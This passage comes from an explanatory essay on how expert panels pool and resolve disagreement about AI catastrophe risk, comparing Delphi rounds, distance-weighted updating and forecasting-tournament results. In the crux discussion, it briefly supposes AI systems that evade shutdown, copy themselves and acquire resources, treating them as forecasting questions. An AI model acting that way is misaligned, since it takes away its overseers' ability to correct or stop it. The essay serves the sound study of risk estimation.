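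A panel of six is too small to divide into groups, so its organiser would have to rely on the experts' stated reasons, which people can invent after the fact. The organiser would also need to measure the spread of their estimates in both percentage points and odds, since the gap between the experts at 1% and 20% grew on one scale and stayed the same on the other.

The accuracy check gives only indirect evidence about forecasts of catastrophe. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with estimates of long-run risk, so a procedure that improves forecasts of next year's benchmarks may do nothing for forecasts of extinction. An organiser who finds no gain in accuracy on the short-term questions has good reason to distrust a narrower range of long-term forecasts, but a gain would be a weaker reason to trust that range.

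Distance-weighted updating always fails the information check, because the experts take no part in the updating. It might still pass the accuracy check on some subjects, as it narrowly did on football.

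## What Delphi rounds do to disagreement

In a Delphi study, unlike in distance-weighted updating, the experts decide whether to change their answers. Why they change them and how far apart they end up depend partly on what the organiser shows them and when the rounds stop.

### How a Delphi study works

Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, developed the method in the 1950s. Dalkey and Helmer (1963), in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, stated its aim as "the most reliable opinion consensus" of a group of experts. A typical study has four steps:

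1. The organiser sends every expert the same questionnaire, and they answer privately.
2. The organiser summarises the answers and the reasons for them, without names, so that nobody defers to a famous colleague.
3. The experts read the summary, then keep or change their answers.
4. The organiser repeats steps 2 and 3 for a fixed number of rounds, or until the answers agree or stop changing.

*Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version of Delphi with four questionnaires. The feedback centred on the interquartile range, which contains the middle half of the answers, and the organiser invited experts outside that range to defend their answers or reconsider them.

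Samotsvety's six forecasters gave 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%, so their interquartile range runs from 2% to 35%. Only the forecasters at 1% and 40% fall outside it and would have to defend their estimates. If both gave in and moved to the nearest edge of the range, nobody would be outside it, and the pressure to converge would stop with the estimates still spanning 33 percentage points.

A lopsided panel is more vulnerable to agreeing too soon. If eight experts say 2% and two say 30%, the interquartile range runs from 2% to 2%, so only the two dissenters have to give reasons, unless the organiser asks everyone to. If both dissenters give in, the panel is unanimous at 2% after one revision. Distance-weighted updating would at least have ended at 3.6%. But in a Delphi study the dissenters can also keep their estimates or persuade the other eight.

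Delphi rounds usually bring answers closer together. Dalkey's *Experiments in Group Prediction* (1968) reported that in most of RAND's experiments, a wide initial spread of answers shrank with every round. Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974) called conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and recommended replacing it for anything beyond informal exercises. A shrinking spread doesn't rebut Sackman's criticism, because conformity would shrink it too.

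### Delphi beside distance-weighted updating

| | Delphi | Distance-weighted updating |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the weights | Each expert, usually without stating them | A formula, from epsilon and the distances between opinions |
| What the experts see | A summary of the answers, usually with reasons | Nothing |
| Can new information enter? | Yes, through the reasons | No |
| Can an expert refuse to move? | Yes | No |
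| Number of rounds | Usually two to four | From a few to thousands, depending on epsilon |
| Where it ends | Usually with a narrower range | Always in full agreement |
| Does anyone score the answers? | Not as part of the method | No, the quadratic score only serves to justify the weights |

Experts in a Delphi study don't state how much weight they give the group, but an organiser can work it out afterwards:

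implied weight on the group = (old answer − new answer) / (old answer − group's answer)

An expert who moves from 30% to 23% after seeing a median of 2% has moved 7 of the 28 points toward the group, which implies a weight of 25% on its view. Staying at 30% would imply a weight of zero, which epsilon rules out in distance-weighted updating. Organisers who keep the answers from each round could use this calculation to test Carvalho and Larson's assumption that experts discount distant opinions. If the assumption is right, experts who start further from the group should show smaller implied weights.

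### Reasons or the majority

The implied weight shows how far an expert moved but not why. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) provides some evidence on the reasons. It compares a panel of nine human security experts with panels of language models that answered the same questions about ransomware. Lorenz and Fritz had another model classify 1,862 written rationales. The human panel's spread fell by about a quarter between the two rounds, yet only 0.6% of the human rationales mentioned the panel's average or the feedback. Lorenz and Fritz conclude that people move towards the average too and "just do not write it down".

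They may be right, but the nine experts also discussed their estimates in an online workshop between the rounds, and could have changed them because of what someone said there. Separating the two explanations would take a randomised comparison like the one in the test for premature agreement.

One of the model panels is a much clearer case of following the majority. Its members were five copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, each playing a different kind of security expert. One question asked for the average ransom from a successful attack. The briefing gave a 30% chance that the victim pays and an average payment of $550,000 when they do. The organisers meant the panellists to start from the $550,000, and one did, answering $575,000. The other four multiplied the two figures to get $165,000 and answered between $170,000 and $180,000.

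The feedback included the average, $254,000, and a note that one expert was much higher. That panellist then cut its answer to $275,000, explaining, "I was an outlier on the high side for ransom. Should moderate downward." Its implied weight on the group was 93%, though it had heard no argument that its reading of the question was wrong. The panel's spread shrank because the only member who had understood the question moved toward the others.

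A panel of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 split four to one in the same way, but its dissenter kept its answer and explained that the others had probably confused the size of a ransom with the chance of payment. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, every panellist on both panels gave a first estimate within 6% of $550,000. Distance-weighted updating would have brought the original Opus panel to roughly $200,000, with no sign that anyone had misread the question.

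People can also resist a wrong number, at least on a subject they know. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) asked a cybersecurity expert to review twelve probability estimates, three of which they had secretly falsified along with the supporting reasons. The expert objected to all three. But this was only one reviewer, who didn't have to disagree with a majority.

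### Stopping at consensus or at stability

An organiser can end the rounds when the answers are close enough together (*consensus*) or when they stop changing, however far apart they are (*stability*). Suppose that on the panel with eight experts at 2% and two at 30%, every expert gives the same answer in the third round as in the second. Under a stability rule, the organiser would stop there and report a split. A consensus rule would require a fourth round and perhaps a fifth, and the panel would finish soonest if the two experts at 30% gave in to the majority.

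Stability can also mislead. If Ann moves from 10% to 40% while Bob moves from 40% to 10%, the group's distribution stays the same even though both have changed their minds. The organiser therefore has to check individual answers. Experts may also stop revising because they are tired of the questionnaire.

Under distance-weighted updating, the result of a stability rule would depend on epsilon. Suppose the organiser stops as soon as a round changes the gap between Ann and Bob by less than 0.1 percentage points. With an epsilon of 0.0001, the calculation stops after one round and the organiser reports a stable disagreement of almost 30 points, whereas with an epsilon of 0.01 it runs until Ann and Bob agree.

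### Three rounds with 272 AI experts

Saeri and colleagues decided in advance to hold three rounds. They ran them in September, October and November 2025 and published the results in June 2026. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and they rated the severity of a risk only if they said they had relevant knowledge of it, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency in AI systems.

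For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. An expert might put 20 points on "minor", 50 on "substantial", 25 on "severe" and 5 on "catastrophic", which means a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2030. The experts did this once for a world with no additional measures against AI risks and once for a world with "pragmatic" and cost-effective ones.

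In later rounds, the experts saw histograms of the panel's answers, their colleagues' anonymous comments, and a summary of those comments. An AI system wrote at least some of the summaries. The histograms covered everyone who had answered, but far fewer people gave reasons. In the example that Saeri and colleagues reproduce, on AI systems that pursue their own goals, 125 experts rated the risk, but the feedback contains only twelve comments on experts' reasoning. Experts who wanted to follow the majority could therefore see exactly where it was, but they had much less information about its reasons.

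Some experts read the comments and argued with them. One dismissed other people's explanation of where AI bias comes from as "mere hand-waving". Another, writing about systems that work less well for some groups of people, pointed out that colleagues seemed to be measuring harm differently, with some counting all the harm such a system does and others counting only the harm beyond what would happen without AI. Averaging the answers would not have revealed that misunderstanding.

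The organisers also pre-filled each expert's earlier answers to save time, so an expert who skipped the feedback kept the old answer by default. A stable answer is therefore weaker evidence of a considered view, because the expert might only have clicked "next". Pre-filling probably also reduced the pressure to conform, since moving towards the majority took more effort than keeping the old answer.

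Of the 272 experts, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds. Dropouts can change the spread even if nobody changes their mind. If one of the two worried experts on the panel of ten stops answering, the mean falls from 7.6% to 5.1%, and the remaining experts look more united. An organiser can check for this by comparing the first-round answers of those who left and those who stayed.

Saeri and colleagues do not mention paying panellists for accuracy. Many of the panellists co-authored the paper, which may have given them an incentive to take part but not to favour any particular answer.

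### Where the study tested for consensus

The organisers tested for consensus on which groups and industries are most vulnerable to each risk and on who is responsible for addressing it. Experts answered on a scale from 1 to 5. An answer counted as a consensus if at least 90% of experts were within one point of the median and enough of them chose the median itself. The paper's methods section sets that second threshold at more than 60%, while its supplement sets it at more than 50%.

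The panel reached consensus 81% of the time when the median rating of a group's vulnerability was 5, but only 14% of the time when it was 3. Saeri and colleagues infer that experts agree most about who is highly vulnerable. The scale may explain part of the difference. Because 5 is the highest possible answer, a median of 5 means at least half the experts answered exactly 5, so the panel passes the supplement's second threshold almost automatically. However, the 90% condition is harder to meet at the top of the scale, where only 4 and 5 are within one point of the median.

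The organisers set no consensus threshold for severity, because they judged the usual ones unsuitable for answers given as probability distributions. They also considered rules based on stability, but thought readers would find them harder to interpret. They report that experts "diverge sharply" over how much probability to give catastrophe, and say that Delphi "exposes rather than resolves" this disagreement.

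The experts also disagreed about what to worry about most. They were asked to choose three of the 24 risks, and only 26.8% picked the most popular one, weapons and cyberattacks.

### How much disagreement was left

The published error margins allow a rough estimate of how far apart the experts were on catastrophe. The 95% confidence interval for a mean is about 3.92 standard errors wide, and the standard error is the standard deviation of the answers divided by the square root of the number of experts, n. So

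standard deviation ≈ √n × width of the interval / 3.92

The table applies this to the five risks that the panel rated most severe, assuming that no additional safety measures are taken.

| Risk | Experts | Mean chance of catastrophe | 95% interval for the mean | Estimated standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 27 points |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 29 points |
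| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 29 points |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 20 points |
| False information | 71 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 20 points |

In every row the standard deviation is larger than the mean, and it would be even if only 79% of the listed experts had answered in the last round. Since nobody can answer below zero, a spread this wide means many experts were well below the mean and some were far above it. For dangerous capabilities, a panel with three-quarters of its members at 6% and the rest at 68% would have about the same mean and standard deviation as the real panel.

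MIT's summary lists among its top takeaways that 18 of the 24 risks reach 10%. Because the estimates are so widely spread, this doesn't mean that most experts gave 10% or more. On the invented panel just described, three-quarters gave only 6%.

With a very small epsilon, distance-weighted updating would give that panel an estimate of 12.2% instead of 21.5%, a tenth of the way from the larger camp to the smaller. If the answers on competitive dynamics were distributed the same way, the estimate would be 9.4% instead of their mean of 16.6%, which would put it below the 10% level that Saeri and colleagues use to compare risks. Changing the pooling rule could therefore take a risk off the list of 18 without any expert becoming less worried.

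Some of the remaining disagreement may come from experts interpreting the question differently. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have had different kinds of catastrophe in mind, such as deaths or financial losses. They deliberately kept the description of "pragmatic" safety measures short, so experts may also have imagined different policies. But they think the lack of historical cases matters too, because experts disagreed more about risks such as misaligned AI than about those with precedents, such as cybercrime. Another round with clearer definitions could reduce the disagreement caused by different interpretations, but it couldn't provide historical cases.

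The experts still disagreed widely about the chance of catastrophe after three rounds, but the study doesn't show whether they had disagreed more at the start. Neither the results nor the methods section reports the spread of estimates in each round. Saeri and colleagues have made their data public, so if it includes the answers from every round, someone could check. The fairest comparison would follow only the 214 experts who finished, so that dropouts don't affect the result.

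### IDEA, a protocol that keeps the disagreement

The 2025 AI risk models used a variant of Delphi called IDEA, short for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate. Experts make their own estimates, discuss them as a group, and then estimate again privately. The organiser combines the second set of estimates. For each quantity, experts give the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range.

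Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied IDEA to ransomware attacks on small businesses. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached agreed to take part. Each expert made up to 50 estimates per round, of quantities such as the number of criminal groups, the attacks each would attempt, the chance of success and the damage, given AI systems at five levels of ability. Superforecasters led the discussion and pressed the experts on their reasons.

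IDEA doesn't need the experts to agree, because of how the organisers combine the answers. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every quantity from that expert's ranges, and calculates the total damage. It repeats this many times, with each expert equally likely to be picked. The resulting distribution includes every expert's view, so two experts who disagree will produce two clusters of results, or one wide cluster, instead of a compromise that neither believes.

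Sampling one expert at a time also keeps each expert's answers together. Suppose Ann expects 20 groups to attempt one attack each, with a 5% chance of success, while Bob expects 5 groups with a 20% chance. Both expect one successful attack. Averaging their answers to each question gives 12.5 groups with a 12.5% chance, or 1.56 successful attacks, and distance-weighted updating would give the same result if an organiser applied it to each question separately. Sampling keeps the expected number at one, but the disagreement stays visible only if the organiser publishes the whole distribution, not just its average.

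Murray and colleagues also measured whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, with a mean of 0.38. They consider a high correlation reasonable, because an expert who learns that equally informed colleagues disagree has reason to be less sure. They acknowledge that this assumes everyone has the same information, and that the whole group might be wrong.

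The study also included some odd answers. One expert gave an estimate one-third of the baseline for attackers without AI, and another gave the same estimate for all five levels of AI ability. These may have been mistakes or unusual opinions.

### Language models as the panel

Expert panels are slow and expensive. Lorenz and Fritz propose using language models for every role. Each panellist gets the same evidence and a different *persona*, a description of the expert it should imitate, such as a malware analyst or a compliance officer. The panellists give estimates and reasons, another model acts as organiser and summarises the answers anonymously, and the panellists estimate again. Rerunning the ransomware study this way cost about $11 with GPT-5.1 and $76 with Claude Opus 4.1, and took eleven minutes with either.

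Lorenz and Fritz tested accuracy on three benchmarks of how well AI agents perform cybersecurity tasks. They hid one agent's score and asked a panel of five to estimate it from the other scores. The two models' estimates had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true scores and an average error of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. Guessing the average of the other agents' scores gave errors of 12 to 20 points. When they removed the names of the agents and benchmarks, the correlations fell to between −0.40 and 0.30, so the estimates had relied on the models' knowledge of the agents.

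These results are impressive, but they don't test Delphi, because the panellists answered the benchmark questions once, without feedback, and the researchers took the mean. Murray and colleagues tried a second round with their own panel of language models, but it made no significant difference to quality, so they used only one. Neither study shows that feedback makes a panel of models more accurate.

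The comparison with human experts included two rounds. In an earlier study of malware, two human panels had differed by 16.6 points on average. GPT-5.1 came within 5.0 points of one panel, and Opus within 12.8. The models did worse on questions that require more extrapolation. Given a starting figure of ten criminal groups and asked how many there would be with the most capable AI, the human panel gave a median of 30, compared with 27 for GPT-5.1 and 175 for Opus. For sea-level rise from melting ice sheets by 2050 under high warming, both models gave about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human experts' median of 120.

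Estimating the risk of AI catastrophe requires much more extrapolation than any of the benchmark questions, and there is no list of similar cases to base an estimate on. The accuracy figures are therefore a poor guide to how well a panel of models would do. Newer models have since replaced both of these models and might do better, but nobody can check their answers on this question either.

### Whether a model panel's agreement is independent evidence

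The five personas in a single-model panel all draw on the same knowledge. Lorenz and Fritz measured the effect on disagreement in the ransomware study. Before feedback, different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points on average, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After feedback, the difference between personas fell to 0.5 points, but the difference between models barely changed, at 4.4.

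By a rough calculation, the extra personas add little. Suppose 4.8 points is the typical size of an error that all personas on a model share, and 2.4 points is the typical size of an independent error that each persona makes. The variance of one persona's error is then 4.8² + 2.4² = 28.8. Averaging five personas divides only the second term by five, which lowers the variance to 24.2. Averaging about 1.2 fully independent experts with the same individual error would give the same variance.

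Using several models would help, but they may still share errors because they learn from much of the same text. For AI catastrophe, that text includes published surveys, essays and arguments about the risk. If five models all gave 5%, they might be repeating the median from the 2023 survey of AI researchers. Treating their agreement as confirmation of the survey would then count the same opinions twice.

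Human experts read one another's work too, so their agreement isn't fully independent either. But in the ransomware study, Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts varied less than the human ones, and suggested that the personas may have been less diverse than real people.

Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging a model panel's uncertainty by its first-round spread and by the disagreement between different models, because feedback narrows the final spread. An organiser can also use such a panel to check for unclear questions before asking human experts. Running it on the ransom question would have cost a few dollars, and the gap between $175,000 and $575,000 would have shown that the wording needed fixing.

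## What happened when AI-risk forecasters argued for months

The experts in Saeri and colleagues' Delphi study exchanged anonymous comments over three monthly rounds. The Forecasting Research Institute has twice given people who disagree about AI risk much more opportunity to argue, and the two sides stayed far apart both times. Distance-weighted updating, run to convergence, would have produced full agreement in both cases.

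### The 2022 tournament

The institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then worked in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, moved into mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. They could revise their forecasts at each stage. The organisers offered bonuses for persuasive arguments. They also offered bonuses for predicting other participants' answers, because nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to reward it.

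| Median forecast for 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% | 2.2 |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |

The groups differed most on AI and least on nuclear war, measured in percentage points, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear weapons, so at least part of the disagreement seems to be about how fragile the world is rather than about AI in particular.

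The institute reported that few participants, even among the most active, changed their minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) write in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal version of the results, that neither side "materially moved the other's views" in four months of discussion. They find this less puzzling if participants were looking for evidence that confirmed their opinions.

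Several participants blamed the format. One recalled that teammates were mostly anonymous usernames and took more than a week to reply to comments. Another suspected that strong team identities made people stubborn. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was worried about AI, admitted being unprepared for intelligent people who thought recent progress was mostly hype. McCluskey also felt that the discussions produced little after a couple of weeks.

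The experts also dropped out more often (51%) than the superforecasters (19%), so the final expert median comes from an unusually persistent group. About 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of effective altruists, whose movement has long treated AI as a leading threat. If those experts had learned the same arguments from the same people, their estimates would provide less independent evidence than their number suggests.

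### Both groups underestimated AI

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field had nearly identical accuracy, but that both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The last column is the mean of the two probabilities, which is also where distance-weighted updating would end if each group counted as one expert.

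| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 15.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% | 16.1% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 31.8% |
| Gold-medal score at the Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 5.5% |

If each row is treated as a yes-or-no question, the average squared error is 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the experts. The mean of the two groups' forecasts has an error of 0.69, barely better than the 0.70 average of the groups' errors. Merging the forecasts would have removed only about 1% of the error because both groups erred in the same direction, so their errors would not have cancelled out.

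Forecasts of dates had the same problem. The median superforecaster expected AI to win Olympiad gold in 2035, and the median expert expected it in 2030. It happened in July 2025, earlier than any weighted average of the two dates.

Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecast was 0.32 million among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts. In these examples, the experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate.

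The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's forecast, presumably because individual mistakes partly cancelled out. But it was no more accurate than a simple extrapolation of existing trends.

More questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%. One group will score better than the other on this question, but that won't settle who was right about extinction by 2100.

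### Eight weeks with 22 people

The tournament may have been a poor place to argue, with too many questions and too little serious discussion of each. To test this, the institute brought together a smaller group in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The group had eleven "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, and eleven "concerned" participants, mostly AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject.

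The participants read background material, argued on a private forum, and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's position. Moderators ran about 35 of these hour-long calls. Most sceptics also attended three question-and-answer sessions with specialists in AI risk. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

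The forecasters estimated the chance that AI would cause an *existential catastrophe* by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined this as human extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population below one million or yearly output below $1 trillion for at least a million years.

| | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001–2% |
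| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4–55% |

The gap between the medians fell from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9. Measured in percentage points, all of the narrowing seems to have come from the concerned group, whose median moved 5 points towards the sceptics' while the sceptics' median moved 0.02. The formula for implied weight from Delphi studies gives 20% for the concerned group and less than 0.1% for the sceptics.

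This comparison is unfair to the sceptics, who would have had to multiply their estimate by 50 to move five percentage points. In relative terms, the sceptics' median rose by a fifth and the concerned group's fell by a fifth. On the log-odds scale, the implied weights are about 3% for the sceptics and 5% for the concerned group, and the gap between the medians shrinks by 8%. Neither group moved much on these measures, but the sceptics no longer look uniquely stubborn.

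Persuasion doesn't explain all of this small convergence. GPT-4 had come out shortly before the project began, and governments and the public were starting to react. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three cited the political response, including one who went from 60% to 30%. A fourth had learned more about how often species died out after humans appeared, and a fifth had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover that fell short of it. The sixth gave no reason. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error.

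The spread of forecasts fell partly because of new information, so it would be wrong to call the fall premature agreement or to credit the debate with all of it.

The participants seem to have understood one another. Rosenberg and colleagues report that each group could summarise the other's arguments well, both during the project and in later surveys. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *#200*, an episode of the *80,000 Hours* podcast, that there was no evidence that 1,000 hours of discussion would have produced agreement. Nobody has tried 1,000 hours, so there is no direct evidence against it either. But the sceptics had already worked more than twice as long as their opponents, and their median had hardly changed. (Karger also gives 6% and 1% as the tournament's estimates for extinction caused by AI, but these are the figures for extinction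 from any cause.)

The project was small, and the institute chose people because they disagreed. Its results show how firmly two opposed groups held their views, but they don't show how a typical panel of experts would behave.

### Looking for a question that would settle it

Rosenberg and colleagues wanted to find *cruxes*, questions that would resolve by 2030 and change people's estimates for 2100. Suppose Ann puts the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 10% and Bob puts it at 40%. A perfect crux would explain the whole difference. For example, they might agree that the risk is 55% if AI systems learn to evade shutdown by 2030 and 5% if they don't. If Ann thinks there is a 10% chance that they will, her estimate is 0.1 × 55 + 0.9 × 5 = 10%. If Bob thinks the chance is 70%, his is 0.7 × 55 + 0.3 × 5 = 40%.

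Ann and Bob will agree in 2030, at either 55% or 5%. Distance-weighted updating would make them agree today at 25%, a number both know they will abandon. If an organiser published only the 25%, a minister would not learn what to watch for, which is the most useful thing the pair could tell them.

Participants and organisers produced about 250 ideas for cruxes, questions whose answers might narrow the disagreement, and tested 33 of them with quick forecasts. One of the best was whether METR, or a similar organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, would find AI that can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Knowing the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, leaving about 95% of their disagreement.

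The sceptics gave such a finding about a 1% chance. If it did happen, their estimate of the risk would rise from 0.1% to about 1%. They trusted demonstrations more than theoretical arguments, while the concerned group was more willing to follow an argument through several uncertain steps. The concerned group cared most about questions on progress in making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, while the sceptics cared most about questions on lethal technologies and AI that harmfully seeks power.

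The sceptics and the concerned participants largely agreed that AI would become powerful. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically important mental work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They disagreed much more about whether AI would cause a disaster, even when the question allowed for survivors. The median sceptic gave a 1% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 32%.

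The two groups disagreed strongly about timing. Asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450. The average, roughly 2247, is about two centuries from both answers. The groups were much closer on the probability of a set of bad outcomes within the next thousand years, which the concerned group put at 40% and the sceptics at 30%. These outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population, and a severe fall in well-being.

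They also disagreed about how likely AI systems are to develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These disagreements reflected different starting points. The sceptics reasoned that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants thought of the large animals that disappeared from most continents after humans arrived.

A minister might want to know about each of these beliefs, but a merged figure of 12.6% for existential catastrophe leaves them all out. Focusing on the probability could even exaggerate how much the forecasters disagree about policy. One participant argued that policy should be the same whether the chance of losing 60% of humanity is 1% or 25%, since both are far too high.

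### Monthly forecasts without a debate

The institute used these results when it designed the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which has surveyed people about AI roughly monthly since June 2025. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say they left out teams and deliberation partly because debate had not generally resolved disagreements in the tournament. They add, in a summary of earlier projects, that cruxes might still increase consensus.

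The first three survey waves included 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The panellists saw background information, past data and the rules for resolving each question, but not one another's forecasts. The institute publishes results after each wave, so a panellist who answers again months later may have read the group's earlier forecasts. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that giving everyone the same background information could make forecasts less independent.

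In spring 2026, the panel repeated a question from its first wave about how much AI will affect society by 2040. Panellists spread their probabilities over a scale with credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the average expected level in the two waves. Among experts and superforecasters, it included only the 264 who answered both times, so dropouts can't explain the change.

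| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Over nine months, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' rose from 7.86 to 8.06, so the gap between them roughly halved, from 0.36 to 0.17. Both groups ended above the experts' original average, so no weighted average of their starting values could produce either final value. In the 2023 project, the gap between the medians fell by only a fifth, although the participants argued for weeks.

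News about AI is a more likely explanation than mutual influence. The superforecasters had expected less from AI, so the same progress should have surprised them more. AI progress surprised the panel even while the survey was open. One question used METR's measure of how long a software task AI can complete with 80% success, counted in human working time. When the survey began, the record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Less than three weeks later, Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours.

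The figures don't rule out that the published results also influenced some panellists. The gap between experts and the public, who presumably had access to much of the same news, grew from 0.68 to 0.81.

The group averages changed by less than half a level, but 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered theirs by more than one level.

The two groups nearly agree on dates for AGI. The median superforecaster and the median expert both give an 80% chance that most panellists will recognise AGI before 2100. If they do, the median superforecaster expects this in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. These dates depend partly on how quickly panellists recognise AGI, so an expert who expects AGI in 2040 but thinks colleagues will take five years to recognise it should answer 2045.

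The superforecasters also expected faster progress on METR's measure than the experts did, with AI managing eight-hour tasks by 2028 rather than 2030. In 2022, superforecasters had expected slower progress than the experts on the Olympiad question, so an organiser shouldn't assume that the same group will always expect AI to advance faster.

Individual experts can also disagree widely when their groups' medians are close. In the first waves, the median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, but a quarter of experts said 9% or less and another quarter said 30% or more. Murphy and colleagues combined the experts' ranges of likely values into one distribution. Across all questions of this kind, disagreement between experts accounted for 51% of the variance in the combined distribution, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other 49%.

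If an organiser applied distance-weighted updating to the experts' central guesses, the disagreement would disappear without a trace.

Two later waves covered other subjects. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about major risks. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance of an AI incident that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by 2050, higher than the experts' 62%. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes the June–July wave on benefits. The median expert expected American life expectancy in 2100 to be 85 years if AI progress is slow and 95 if it is rapid. Neither wave's published highlights include new forecasts of when AGI will arrive or of AI's impact by 2040.

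### Models in which people keep disagreeing

Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen proposed a model in 1990 that allows people to influence each other without ever agreeing. In DeGroot's model, people average from wherever they ended up in the previous round, and their first opinions gradually lose any special role. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, people return to their first opinion in every round and give it a fixed share of the weight. For two people,

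new opinion = (1 − λ) × own first opinion + λ × other person's current opinion

where λ is the weight on the other person, between 0 and 1. Suppose Ann starts at 10%, Bob starts at 40%, and λ is 0.2. After one round, Ann is at 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 40 = 16% and Bob is at 34%. In the second round, Ann is responding to a Bob who has already moved towards her, so she falls back to 14.8%, while he rises to 35.2%. They settle at 15% and 35%.

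The size of the final gap follows from subtracting one person's formula from the other's. Their first opinions contribute (1 − λ) times the original gap, and their responses to each other subtract λ times the current gap. Once nothing changes any more,

final gap = (1 − λ) × original gap − λ × final gap

and therefore

final gap = original gap × (1 − λ) / (1 + λ)

With λ at 0.2, two-thirds of the original gap remains, leaving Ann and Bob 20 points apart. If λ is below 1, some of the gap remains no matter how many rounds they complete. On larger panels, a weighted average of everyone's current opinions replaces the other person's opinion, and λ can differ from person to person.

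In Hegselmann and Krause's bounded-confidence model, disagreement can survive because people average only the opinions within a fixed threshold of their own. With a threshold of 20 percentage points, Ann and Bob ignore each other and stay at 10% and 40%. With a threshold of 30 points, they meet at 25% after one round. With only two people and a shared threshold, the model allows only full agreement or no movement.

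In distance-weighted updating, experts start by giving themselves most of the weight, as in the Friedkin–Johnsen model, and discount distant opinions, as in the bounded-confidence model. But they don't keep returning to their first opinions, and epsilon keeps every weight above zero, so their disagreement always disappears eventually.

### Which rule fits the 2023 project

The table applies these rules to the medians of the two groups of eleven, treating each group as one person. For the Friedkin–Johnsen model, it uses the value of λ that reproduces the final gap.

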